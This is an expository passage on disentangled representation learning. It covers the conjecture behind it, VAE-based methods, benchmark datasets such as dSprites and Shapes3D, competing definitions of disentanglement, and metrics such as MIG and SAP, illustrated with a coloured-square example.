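# Do disentangled representations recover the factors that natural tasks depend on?

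## Factors, codes and tasks: the conjecture in four claims

A disentangled representation is a learned summary of data that stores each source of variation separately. The idea belongs to representation learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to turn raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a form that makes later problems easier. Much of the work on disentanglement rests on the conjecture that a small number of underlying properties produce what a camera or microphone records, that any given task depends on a few of those properties, and that a program that separated them once could reuse them for many tasks.

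### A coloured square

In a simple example, each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows a coloured square of fixed size and orientation on a black background. A computer stores the image as 12,288 numbers, which are the red, green and blue intensities of its 4,096 pixels. But three numbers determine the whole image: the square's horizontal position x, its vertical position y and its colour c. These are the factors of variation, or factors, meaning underlying properties whose changes help to produce the differences among images. The image is called the observation.

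An encoder is a function, now almost always a neural network, that turns an observation into a much shorter list of numbers. The list is called the code, or representation, and each number in it is a latent dimension. A decoder turns a code back into an image. If the encoder returns (x, y, c), the code is disentangled in the usual sense, because each factor has its own latent dimension. An encoder that returned (x + y, x − y, c) would keep the same information, since x and y can be recovered from their sum and difference, but sliding the square sideways would change two numbers instead of one. Other definitions exist, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) report in their survey, *Disentangled Representation Learning*, that most methods follow something like this one.

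A downstream task is a problem that a learner tries to solve using the code as input. Deciding whether the square is in the left half depends only on x, while deciding whether it is red and near the top depends on c and y. Both tasks are artificial because they are defined directly from the list of factors. A natural task is one that people, animals or deployed systems face, such as checking whether the face at a door belongs to the person named on the pass.

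### Learning a code without labels

People could label every image with its factor values and train the encoder to predict them. But labels cost money, and labelers may leave out factors they find hard to notice, so most research on disentanglement has tried to do without labels.

The usual starting point is the autoencoder, which trains an encoder f and a decoder g together to minimise the error in rebuilding an image o from its code f(o), for instance ½‖o − g(f(o))‖². The code has far fewer numbers than the image, so the encoder has to compress. Compression alone does not separate the factors, and *Independently Controllable Features* (Bengio, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) gives a short argument why. If the encoder ends by applying any reversible scrambling r to the code, and the decoder starts by undoing it, the rebuilt images and the error stay the same. For the square, r could turn (x,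 y, c) into (x + y, x − y, c). The training objective would not favour either code, so any preference for separated factors has to come from something beyond reconstruction.

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, adds noise and a penalty. For each latent dimension the encoder outputs a mean and a variance. Training draws a random value from the bell curve that these two numbers describe, and the decoder must rebuild the image from the draw. The objective to maximise is

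E[log p(o|z)] − KL(q(z|o) ‖ p(z)),

where z is the noisy code, q(z|o) is the encoder's distribution over codes for image o, and p(z) is a fixed reference distribution, usually a standard Gaussian whose dimensions are independent of one another. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from the reference, so the model pays for every bit of detail that it stores. Once training ends, researchers usually drop the noise and take the mean as the code.

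This penalty may help to separate factors because part of it pushes the latent dimensions towards independence. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) splits the penalty, averaged over the dataset, into the amount of information that the code carries about the image and the distance between the overall distribution of codes and the independent reference. Shrinking that distance makes the dimensions more independent. A popular variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the whole penalty by a number β greater than one, which pushes harder for independence but also discards information and so makes the reconstructions worse. Kim and Mnih's own method, FactorVAE, keeps the ordinary VAE penalty at its usual weight and adds a separate one on the dependence among dimensions. They note that independence is not enough, since a code that ignored the image would have perfectly independent dimensions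 but be useless.

### Images with an answer key

Testing whether a code has separated the factors requires knowing what they were. Researchers therefore use computer-drawn images with known factors, called ground-truth factors, whose values the images' makers chose and recorded. The best-known set, *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), is close to the coloured square example. It shows a white shape on a black background, with three shapes (square, ellipse, heart), six sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical ones. Every combination appears once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. Matthey and colleagues describe the set as a "unit test", the programmer's term for a small check that a component does its basic job. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018), usually known as Shapes3D, shows an object in a simple room. It has ten hues each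 for floor, wall and object, eight sizes, four shapes and 15 viewing angles, and every combination again appears once, which makes 480,000 colour images.

Both sets are still in use. *From Core to Detail* (2026) calls them "standard disentanglement benchmarks", and *Variance Fingerprints* (2026) trains on 20,000 images from each, using the factor values only for evaluation. Without known factor values, there are few good ways to evaluate a representation. For photographs of celebrities' faces, Kim and Mnih could only change one latent dimension at a time and look at the pictures the decoder produced.

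Drawing every combination once also makes the factors statistically independent. In *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*, Ridgeway (2016) gives the example of four shapes in four colours, where removing just one of the 16 combinations makes shape and colour dependent. Photographs of the real world leave out many more combinations.

### Acting on the square

Some of the research replaces a fixed set of images with an agent, a program that acts on its surroundings and observes the result. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action at each step, often a probability for each action given the current observation. A reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, and reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward. Bengio, Thomas and colleagues used almost exactly the running example. Their agent saw a small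 square and could push it left, right, up or down, and in a harder version it could also raise or lower the square's colour value. The policy "always push right" changes x but not y or c, which makes x an independently controllable factor. *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a learner could discover some of the factors behind its observations by acting in this way.

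### Where the conjecture came from

The general idea is old. Ridgeway credits the vision scientist Horace Barlow with arguing that codes with independent parts are useful to both brains and computers, and Kim and Mnih cite a 1992 method by Jürgen Schmidhuber that penalised a network whenever one part of its code was predictable from the rest. Most current work cites the version in *Representation Learning*, a review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012; journal version 2013). The review suggested that learning algorithms succeed or fail largely depending on how much their input hides and entangles the factors behind the data.

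The review lists general assumptions about the world that could help a learner with hard problems such as vision and language. Three of them form the core of the conjecture. The first is that several factors generate the data, and what a learner finds out about one factor mostly carries over when the others change. The second is that a subset of the factors behind an input explains much of what the learner wants to predict from it. The third is that different tasks share factors, so examples of one task can help with another. For the square, the encoder would learn x, y and c from many unlabelled images. A handful of labelled images would then be enough for "left half?", and another handful for "red and near the top?".

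The review recommends disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical, rather than building features that ignore irrelevant factors, because nobody can say in advance which factors will be irrelevant. Colour, for example, is a nuisance for the question about the left half but is needed to answer the question about red.

The review cited as support two 2011 competitions on transfer learning, in which a program reuses what it learned on one task for another. Representation-learning methods won both. This is decent evidence that learned representations carry over between tasks, but it doesn't show whether separated factors were the reason. The review also acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to turn "separate the factors" into a training objective.

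### Four claims

The hopes have changed little since. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) lists supervised learning, transfer, learning from very few examples and scientific analysis among the benefits that people have argued for. Getting from the square to those benefits takes four claims, and any of them could fail while the others held:

1. Observations arise from a few separable factors.
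2. Each natural task depends on only some of those factors.
3. A learner can find the factors.
4. Having the factors separated makes tasks easier to learn.

**Few, separable factors.** This claim is about the world, before any learning starts. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) writes its usual form as a two-step process that draws values for a few factors, then draws an observation given those values. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) calls this claim the field's main assumption. The square and dSprites satisfy it by construction, so results on them can't be evidence for it.

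Real scenes are harder to divide into separate factors. In Wang and colleagues' example of a swinging pendulum under a lamp, the pendulum's angle and the lamp's position together determine the shadow's position and length, so the shadow is a visible property of the scene but not a separate one. Ridgeway mentions facial hair and gender, which vary together. Bengio, Thomas and colleagues raise a different problem, which arises when a scene contains several objects. Separate detectors for red, blue, square and circle cannot distinguish a red circle beside a blue square from a red square beside a blue circle. Kim and Mnih concede that their definition suits synthetic data better than most realistic data. Evidence on this claim has to come from recordings of real things, and it should show how many numbers are needed to reproduce them and whether one property can change while the others stay the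 same. To estimate how many numbers are needed, *From Core to Detail* ranks the coordinates of a learned code by entropy, a measure of how much each one varies, and looks for a sharp drop after the first few.

One claim in the conjecture is that each natural task depends on only some of the factors. A task invented for a dataset, such as predicting horizontal position in dSprites, depends on one factor by definition, so even many such tasks would not be evidence about natural ones. Useful evidence would come from collecting tasks that people had independent reasons to care about and counting the factors each one uses. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) provides a convenient set-up for this, with one shared code and a separate linear predictor for each task. If a predictor gives a latent dimension zero weight, the task does not use that dimension. Training in this set-up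 pushes weights towards zero, so a low count would support the claim only if the predictors stayed accurate.

Some tasks would count against the conjecture. Ridgeway suggests that a code for medical test results should probably let the user recover every result. Glasses are a subtler example. A program that checks identities for a secure building should ignore them, or an impostor could get in by wearing the right pair. But to draw a typical picture of someone, a program needs information about which glasses that person tends to wear, which is a relationship between two factors, identity and glasses.

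**Finding the factors.** The evidence here is partly mathematical and partly experimental. Some theorems establish identifiability, a guarantee that the data and the stated assumptions determine the factors up to reordering and rescaling or relabelling each one. Others show that no method could succeed under weaker assumptions, and the scrambling argument about autoencoders is a simpler argument of a similar kind. The experiments train a model on images whose factor values are recorded, then compare its code with those values. In both cases, the results depend heavily on what the learner observes. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) describes a lamp with one switch for power and another for warm or cold light. An agent that flips one switch and compares the result with leaving both alone gets information that photographs of the lamp would not provide.

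**Easier learning.** The natural measure is sample efficiency, meaning how few examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. A fair test holds the information constant and varies only its arrangement. For example, one copy of a learner could get the code (x, y, c) and another (x + y, x − y, c), with both learning to tell whether the square is in the left half. A decision tree, which splits on one number at a time, needs only one split on the separated code. On the mixed code, it has to approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase of splits, which takes more examples. A linear classifier can represent the rule equally well from either code, because x is half the sum of the two mixed numbers. So the benefit may depend on the learner as much as on the code, and *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* ties the expected gain to predictors that use few dimensions.

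Comparisons between codes from trained models are harder to interpret. A β-VAE with a heavy penalty may separate the factors better but also carry less information about the image, and either difference could cause a poor downstream result. Starting from the recorded factors and deliberately mixing them avoids this problem. It also tests the value of separation even if no method can yet find the factors without supervision.

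## What "disentangled" means: rival definitions and hard cases

At least five definitions of "disentangled" are in use. Under all five, (x, y, c) is a disentangled code for the coloured square, but they differ on codes that repeat a factor, encode it nonlinearly or mix it with another. The choice of definition matters for the conjecture because testing whether separated factors help with tasks requires first deciding what counts as separated.

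### One factor, one latent dimension

Informally, a representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one latent dimension. The code (x, y, c) passes this test, while the mixed code (x + y, x − y, c) fails it.

Almudévar and Ortega (2024) point out in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* that the literature contains two versions of this idea. Some papers require each latent dimension to respond to a single factor, while others require each factor to affect a single latent dimension. Suppose x and y take whole values from 0 to 31. The code (32x + y, c) meets only the second requirement, because moving the square in any direction changes only the first number, but that number stores both x and y. The code (x, x², y, c) meets only the first requirement, because each number depends on one factor, but moving the square sideways changes both x and x².

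### Modular, compact and explicit

In 2018 two groups independently broke the informal idea into three properties. The names used here mostly come from Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*:

- Modularity: each latent dimension carries information about at most one factor.
- Compactness: only one or a few latent dimensions carry each factor.
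- Explicitness: a simple rule, such as a linear one, recovers each factor's value from the code.

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, call the same three properties disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and they also try recovering the factors with non-linear rules. The mixed code (x + y, x − y, c) is explicit, since a linear rule undoes the mixing, but it is neither modular nor compact.

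Ridgeway and Mozer would drop compactness from the definition, partly because forcing a network to find the smallest possible code may trap its training in a poor solution. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, reach the same view by proof. Because a code of all zeros is perfectly modular but useless, they also require a weak form of explicitness, meaning that some function, simple or not, recovers the factors. If a code has both properties, a decoder can read each factor from its own part of the code and ignore the rest. A decoder can sometimes do this even when the code is not modular. For example, if a code has three parts and each is a full copy of (x, y, c), a decoder can take x from one part, y from another and c from the last.

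A modular code is often compact anyway. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) observes that when a code represents every factor and has exactly as many dimensions as factors, perfect modularity implies perfect compactness.

A stored number can carry information about only one factor and still change when another factor changes. Suppose that all squares are red or blue, and that an encoder stores the position x for red squares but 31 − x for blue ones. If every position is equally common for both colours, the stored number carries information about x but none about colour, so it passes as modular. But repainting the square changes the number. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) calls this kind of flip the reference ambiguity, and proves that labels marking which images share an object do not remove it. Zhang and Sugiyama's version of modularity excludes the flip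 because it requires the number to stay the same whenever the other factors change. Almudévar and Ortega designed a condition for factors that occur together, such as a banana's shape and its yellowness. It requires that, once x is known, the stored number add no information about the other factors, which also excludes the flip because x and the stored number together determine the colour.

Looking at decoded pictures can mislead in a similar way. In the code (x − y, y, c), raising the first number while holding the others fixed only moves the decoded square sideways, because x is the sum of the first two numbers. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) would describe that dimension as restricted to x, but it notes that a restricted dimension may be neither modular nor compact. Here the first number is neither, because it also varies with y and cannot determine x by itself.

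### Statistical independence

A different tradition defines a code as disentangled when its dimensions are statistically independent, so that p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(zₙ). Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, write full separation as I(zᵢ, z≠ᵢ) = 0, which means that dimension i shares no information with the other dimensions taken together. *L-VAE* (2025) uses a related definition. It assumes that independent Gaussian sources generate the images and aims to give each source its own part of the code.

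Anyone can check independence from the codes alone, without a list of factors. But codes that nobody would call disentangled can also have independent dimensions. Suppose a square that leaves the grid on one side reappears on the other, and all positions are equally common. Let s be x + y, wrapping around the grid in the same way. Whatever y is, s is equally likely to take any value, so the dimensions of (s, y, c) are independent even though moving the square up changes two of them. A similar problem arises on an ordinary grid if x and y are independent Gaussians with equal variance, because x + y and x − y are then independent too. Eastwood and Williams recall the general result that a learner can recover such factors only up to a rotation.

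Do and Tran conclude that independence must be combined with a list of predefined concepts. They argue that each separate part of the code should correspond to "a concept defined by humans".

### Symmetries of the world

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) starts from the changes a world can undergo rather than its factors. Its definition needs three mathematical ideas.

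A group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the reverse of each member, and the result of doing any two members in a row. An action specifies what each transformation does to some set of things, such as states of the world or codes. An encoder is equivariant if transforming the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then transforming the code. In symbols, f(g·w) = g·f(w), where w is a state of the world, g is a transformation, and f is the full mapping from state to image to code.

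Their example has one object on a grid that wraps around, with a hue that moves in steps around a colour circle. With six columns, six rows and six hues, there are 216 states. Six steps to the right bring the object back to its start, so the rightward steps form a group, Gx. Upward steps form Gy and hue steps form Gc. Steps from different groups give the same result in either order, and every transformation combines exactly one member of each group. The whole group therefore splits into subgroups, G = Gx × Gy × Gc. A code is disentangled with respect to this split if the encoder is equivariant and the code divides into subspaces so that each subgroup acts only on its own subspace.

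Suppose the columns are numbered from 0 to 5 and the square's code is (5, 2, 4). A step right moves the square to column 0, which changes its code to (0, 2, 4). The rule "add one to the first number, but go from 5 back to 0" makes the same change to the code, so (x, y, c) qualifies.

Higgins and colleagues also define a stricter linear version, which *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) restates and builds on. It requires each step to act on the code as a matrix, so one real number per factor is no longer enough. A linear action on a single number multiplies it by some constant a. Six steps right return to the starting column, so a⁶ = 1 and a is either 1 or −1, which allows at most two different values for six columns. Two numbers are enough, because the code can store column x as the point (cos 60x°, sin 60x°) on a circle, and a step right then rotates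 the point by 60°. When Higgins and colleagues trained a VAE variant on a grid world of this kind, it learned roughly (x, y, c) with each number rescaled, which kept the three factors separate but lost the wrap-around.

Whether a code counts as disentangled depends on how we split the group. If we split it into position and colour only, (x + y, x − y, c) is disentangled, since the first two numbers together make up the position subspace. A six-step cycle also splits into a two-step and a three-step cycle, so a code could store whether the column number is odd and, separately, its remainder after division by three. (Higgins and colleagues illustrate further splitting with cycles of four, but a cycle of four does not split into two cycles of two.) A split can even mix position and colour, because "one step right and one hue onward" also generates a six-step cycle. With that cycle as a subgroup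 alongside Gy and Gc, the code (x, y, c − x), counted around the circle, is disentangled. Higgins and colleagues call such mixtures possible but not natural.

Zhang and Sugiyama show that the definition also admits the all-zero code, because that code never changes. They fix this by requiring the code to keep enough information.

### The factors, up to order and relabelling

The last definition comes from theorems about identifiability. A code is disentangled if its dimensions pair one to one with the factors and each dimension zᵢ is an invertible function of its paired factor vᵢ, so that zᵢ = hᵢ(vᵢ). The code (c, −x, y³) meets this definition. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, give the example of a latent dimension that is an invertible function of a rectangle's length. Eastwood and Williams have a narrower ideal, in which the code may reorder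 and rescale the factors but not transform them nonlinearly.

This definition guarantees modularity, compactness and full recovery, but not explicitness in the linear sense. With six columns, h could shuffle the column numbers into any order. A learner deciding whether the square was in the left half would then have to memorise the answer for each column. The problem is milder when x and h are both continuous, since h can then only stretch, squeeze or reverse the scale.

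The table compares five codes for the wrapping grid, with all 216 states equally common. "Modular" means that each number depends on at most one factor, and "compact" means that each factor has exactly one number. The symmetry column assumes the split into x, y and hue.

| Code | One factor, one dimension | Modular | Compact | Factors recoverable | Independent | Symmetry | Identifiable form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
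| (x, y, c) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (x + y, x − y, c) | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| (x + y wrapped, y, c) | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| (cos 60x°, sin 60x°, y, c) | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| (0, 0, 0) | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |

### Rotation

If a model stores the rotation angle of the dSprites heart as a number from 0 to 360, it gives very different codes to the images at 359° and 1°, which look almost the same. Any single-number code must either jump like this somewhere or give two different angles the same value, because the number has to return to where it began after a full turn.

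The pair (sin θ, cos θ) solves the problem, and it is Ridgeway and Mozer's main reason for leaving compactness out of the definition. The pair also satisfies the symmetry definition. It fails independence, because a sine of 1 forces the cosine to be 0, and it fails identifiability unless the definition lets one factor occupy several dimensions. Eastwood and Williams keep compactness as a criterion, but concede that a model with a standard Gaussian reference cannot be expected to hold a circular factor in one dimension. When they trained models on pictures of a teapot, several latent dimensions resembled sines and cosines of the viewing angle.

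Rotation in three dimensions is a harder case. Turning an object 90° about one axis and then 90° about another leaves it in a different pose from making the same turns in the opposite order. The group of 3D rotations therefore doesn't split into one subgroup per axis, so the symmetry definition requires all three angles to share one subspace, even though many people would list them as three factors.

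Qiu (2022), in *Commutativity and Disentanglement from the Manifold Perspective*, proves that smoothly varying factors that are genuinely distinct can serve as separate coordinates, at least locally, if and only if the order of changing them makes no difference. Shifting an object and rotating it about the centre of the image do not meet this condition. A square three units to the right of the centre lands at (3, 3) if it is rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise about the centre and then shifted three units right, but at (0, 6) if it is shifted first.

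Someone could still generate images from one rotation setting and two shift settings, and a code could match those settings perfectly. But if the shift is applied after the rotation, changing the rotation setting turns the object about its own shifted centre, not the centre of the image. The code would then satisfy the identifiability definition, which requires a match with the settings, but not the symmetry definition for the operations the maker intended.

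### Colour and hairstyle

Shapes3D records colour as a single factor, hue. Eastwood and Williams instead used three factors for their teapot images, sampling the amounts of red, green and blue separately. Going from red to yellow raises only the green, and going from yellow to green lowers only the red. A latent dimension that tracks hue perfectly therefore depends on more than one of the teapot factors, so it is not modular with respect to them. Under the Shapes3D labels, a code with separate numbers for red, green and blue is not compact, because it spreads hue over several dimensions. Higgins and colleagues allow either description, since both fit inside a colour subspace.

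Whether red, green and blue are independent depends on how the colours were sampled. They are independent in the teapot images but not in a set of fully saturated, fully bright hues, where one of the three is always at its maximum and another at zero.

Hairstyle shows how much the list of factors can depend on who writes it. Eastwood and Williams mention it as a single dimension that a code for faces might have. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) also treats it as one factor, with eleven possible values that include "long", "curly" and "tied up", although hair can be all three at once. A vision-language model generated that factor from the data, and its hairstyle labels matched human labels for 81% of a 100-image sample, compared with 95% for facial hair. *Mixed-Modality Dual Face-Hair Retrieval* (2026) instead splits hairstyle into geometric shape, distinctive styling and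 combing direction, after studying how annotators explained their judgements. A code with one number for each of those three could be perfectly compact by the 2026 list but not by a list with a single entry for hairstyle.

### Pictures that look the same

A square looks the same after a 90° turn. If a dataset records one picture as 10° and an identical one as 100°, no encoder can recover the recorded angle, so every encoder fails on explicitness and identifiability. Zhang and Sugiyama exclude such cases by assuming that different factor values always produce different observations.

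If we recorded the square's angle only up to 90°, the range of the orientation factor would depend on shape, because dSprites also contains ellipses, which look the same after 180°, and hearts, which look the same only after a full turn. Shape and orientation would then no longer be fully separate.

The symmetry definition also fails here. Suppose the group includes a transformation that turns a square into a heart and leaves its orientation unchanged. Squares at 0° and 90° look alike, so they get the same code. Equivariance then requires the transformed code to match both a heart at 0° and a heart at 90°, so the encoder must give two visibly different hearts the same code. Higgins and colleagues recognise that different states can produce the same observation, and suggest that an agent could look again from another position. That works when one object hides another, but squares at 0° and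 90° look alike from every position.

Two identical squares cause the same difficulty. An encoder could list either the left or the right one first, and *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning* (2023) notes that both orders give equally valid disentangled codes. If someone nudges one of the squares, no one can tell from the picture alone whether it was "square one" or "square two".

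Reordering the dimensions once for the whole dataset would be harmless, and the identifiability definition allows it, but the order can also change from picture to picture. If the two squares slowly trade places, the final picture is identical to the first, so an encoder that sees only the picture must give both the same code. The numbers that described one square must therefore jump to describing the other at some point during the swap. *FSPool* (2019) shows the same jump with the corners of a single rotating square, and notes that standard networks typically can't represent jumps. Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2023) prove in *The Responsibility Problem in Neural Networks with Unordered Targets* that there are uncountably many such jumps.

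One solution is to require less separation. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023) aims for a representation that keeps each object's properties together in its own slot, but does not require separate numbers for position and colour within that slot.

### Where the list comes from

Every definition here except independence requires someone to first supply a list of factors or transformations. Qiu considers that choice arbitrary, because the same data usually have several meaningful coordinate systems and the observer decides what counts as meaningful.

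Higgins and colleagues reply that the structure of the world makes one split natural, and they expect agents to find it by acting and noticing what stays the same. Gravity, for instance, makes vertical movement different from horizontal. Bengio and colleagues had already suggested another clue, that only a few factors tend to change from one moment to the next. This clue would count against (x, y, c − x), because an ordinary sideways slide changes two of its numbers. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) takes a related approach, characterising factors by how they act on the observed variables rather than by how often their values occur together. It proves that under several versions of this condition the data determine the factors, though only as groups of dimensions.

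The reply helps because it gives a reason to reject codes that mix position with colour, which independence alone does not. But Higgins and colleagues assume that a useful split is given and leave finding the natural one to future work. There may also be more than one natural split. On a chessboard, each rook move changes only one of x and y, while each bishop move changes only one of x + y and x − y. Whether a piece is in the left half of the board depends on one of the rook's factors but on both of the bishop's, so even the claim that a task depends on few factors is relative to the chosen list of factors.

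## How disentanglement is scored

The usual scores for disentanglement take the list of factors as given and compare a trained encoder's codes with the ground-truth values of those factors. *Measuring Disentanglement* groups the scores by how they compare the two. Some hold one factor fixed and check which part of the code stays constant. Others measure how much information each latent dimension carries about each factor, and others train a model to predict the factors from the code.

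In the formulas below, v₁ to v_K are the factors and z₁ to z_L are the latent dimensions. The test cases are two flawed codes from the earlier coloured-square example. The doubled code (x, x², y, c) is modular but not compact, and the packed code (32x + y, c) is compact but not modular. As before, x and y run from 0 to 31, and every combination of position and colour is equally common.

### Holding one factor fixed

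Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) proposed an early score of this kind in *β-VAE*, and later papers call it the BetaVAE score. It has four steps:

1. Pick one factor k at random.
2. Draw n pairs of images. The two images in a pair share the value of factor k and differ randomly in everything else.
3. Encode both images, take the absolute difference in each latent dimension, and average over the pairs: d = (1/n) Σ |z⁽ᵃ⁾ − z⁽ᵇ⁾|.
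4. Repeat many times and train a linear classifier to predict k from d. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new examples.

With the code (x, y, c), fixing x makes the first entry of d exactly zero, so the classifier only has to learn which entry goes with which factor. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 1/K. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) averages 64 pairs for each d, trains the classifier on 10,000 examples and tests it on 5,000.

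The score measures modularity only loosely. The packed code gets 100% even though its first number stores both factors. That number changes by about 11 on average when x is fixed and by about 340 when y is fixed, so a linear classifier can easily identify which factor was fixed.

Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score partly because the BetaVAE score can also give full marks to a code that leaves out one factor. Their procedure replaces the trained classifier with a vote:

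1. Pick a factor k, fix it at a random value, and draw a batch of images in which everything else varies.
2. Encode the batch and divide each latent dimension by its standard deviation over the whole dataset, so that a dimension cannot look still merely because its numbers are small.
3. Find the dimension j with the lowest variance. This counts as one vote linking dimension j to factor k.
4. Repeat, and let Vⱼₖ be the number of votes linking j to k. Each dimension then predicts the factor for which it has the most votes.

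The score is the share of votes that these predictions get right:

FactorVAE = Σⱼ maxₖ Vⱼₖ / (total number of votes).

Suppose x, y and c are each held fixed 100 times. The first dimension gets all 100 votes for x, the third gets all 100 for c, and the votes for y split 70 to the second dimension and 30 to the first. The score is (100 + 70 + 100)/300 = 0.9. Kim and Mnih used 800 votes, each based on 100 images, after removing any dimension that carried no information. Locatello and colleagues measure accuracy on a new set of votes.

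Because each dimension can predict only one factor, a code with two dimensions cannot score above 2/3 on three factors, and the packed code scores about that. The doubled code still scores 100%, because both copies of x stay constant when x is fixed and a vote for either one counts as correct. *Measuring Disentanglement* also found that this metric gave perfect scores to codes that stored every factor two or four times. The metric is therefore better read as a measure of modularity alone, although Ridgeway and Mozer list compactness among the properties it covers.

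The Interventional Robustness Score, which Locatello and colleagues also implement, uses no classifier. It fixes one factor, changes another, and records the largest distance the code moves. The score is one minus that distance, averaged and normalised, so a code unaffected by the other factors would score 1.

All these scores require images with a chosen factor held fixed. Such images are easy to get from dSprites, but Kim and Mnih point out that getting them may be impossible when the data leave out some combinations of factor values.

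### Measuring shared information

Information scores need only a sample of images with their factor values. They use mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(z; v) = H(v) − H(v|z).

H(v) is the entropy of v, the uncertainty about its value, and H(v|z) is the uncertainty that remains after observing z. If x takes 32 equally common positions, its entropy is 5 bits, so a latent dimension that determines x shares 5 bits with it, and a dimension unrelated to x shares none. Unlike correlation, mutual information does not depend on whether the relationship is linear.

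The Mutual Information Gap, or MIG, comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. For each factor, it finds the two latent dimensions that share the most information with that factor and takes the difference between them:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z_first; vₖ) − I(z_second; vₖ)] / H(vₖ).

Dividing by the factor's entropy keeps the result between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues considered using only the largest value for each factor, but that would give overly high scores to codes with duplicate dimensions and to codes in which each dimension contains a fair amount of information about several factors. Subtracting the second-largest value lowers the score in both cases.

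In the doubled code, two dimensions each carry 5 bits about x, so the gap for x is 0. The gaps for y and c are 1, so MIG is 2/3. The packed code scores 1 because each factor has exactly one dimension that carries all its information. Sharing a dimension between x and y doesn't lower this score, because MIG measures compactness.

Ridgeway and Mozer's Modularity score starts from the same table of mutual information but works through it one latent dimension at a time. If v* is the factor that dimension j carries most information about, the score for that dimension is

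Modularityⱼ = 1 − Σ I(zⱼ; vₖ)² / [(K − 1) I(zⱼ; v*)²],

where the sum runs over all factors except v*. The overall score is the average over dimensions. A dimension that is informative about one factor gets 1, and a dimension equally informative about all of them gets 0. The first number in the packed code shares 5 bits with x, 5 with y and none with c, so it gets 1 − 25/(2 × 25) = 0.5. The second number gets 1, and the average is 0.75. The doubled code gets 1. Modularity and MIG thus rank the two codes in opposite orders, as they should if they measure different properties.

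A code that stored only x would also get 1 for Modularity. To detect missing factors, Ridgeway and Mozer add a second measurement, explicitness. For each value of each factor, they train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to identify the images with that value using the whole code. They then average the classifiers' areas under the curve (AUC). A classifier's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random image with the value above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect classification gives 1.

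Later variants try to make MIG sensitive to packing as well. *Measuring Disentanglement* describes one, MIG-sup, that takes the gap between the two factors each dimension is most informative about. Another, JEMMIG, adds the joint entropy of a factor and its best dimension:

JEMMIGₖ = H(vₖ, z_first) − I(z_first; vₖ) + I(z_second; vₖ).

A lower score is better. For x in the code (x, y, c), the score is 5 − 5 + 0 = 0 bits. In the packed code, it is 10 − 5 + 0 = 5 bits, because that code's first number also contains the 5 bits of y.

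These calculations assume exact mutual information. With trained models, researchers have to estimate it, often by sorting each latent dimension's values into bins and counting. Locatello and colleagues use 10,000 images and 20 bins. Twenty equal bins would keep most of the packed number 32x + y's information about x but nearly none about y, so the packed code would no longer get a perfect MIG.

### Predicting the factors

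The Separated Attribute Predictability score, or SAP, replaces mutual information with simple prediction. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) introduced it in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*. For a continuous factor, they fit a straight line that predicts the factor from one latent dimension and record R², the share of the factor's variance that the line explains:

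R²ⱼₖ = [Cov(zⱼ, vₖ) / (σ_zⱼ σ_vₖ)]².

For a categorical factor, such as shape, they record classification accuracy instead. Dimensions that hardly vary get 0. SAP is then the average, over factors, of the gap between the best and second-best dimension:

SAP = (1/K) Σₖ (S_first,ₖ − S_second,ₖ),

where S is the table of R² values and accuracies.

Like MIG, SAP measures compactness, and Kumar and colleagues say that one dimension can capture several factors even when the score is high. SAP with R² measures only linear relationships. In the doubled code, a linear fit on x² predicts x with an R² of 0.93, so the gap for x is 0.07 rather than 0. In the packed code, a linear fit on 32x + y explains only about 0.1% of the variance in y, so the gap for y is close to 0, whereas MIG gives y a gap of 1.

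SAP scores tend to be low. The six models in Kumar and colleagues' main comparison on dSprites scored from 0.04 to 0.55 on SAP but from 81% to 99% on the BetaVAE score, so what counts as a good score depends on the metric.

### Matching dimensions to factors

Another common approach keeps the table of R² values but looks for the best one-to-one pairing of latent dimensions with factors:

matched R² = max over pairings π of (1/K) Σₖ R²(z_π(k), vₖ).

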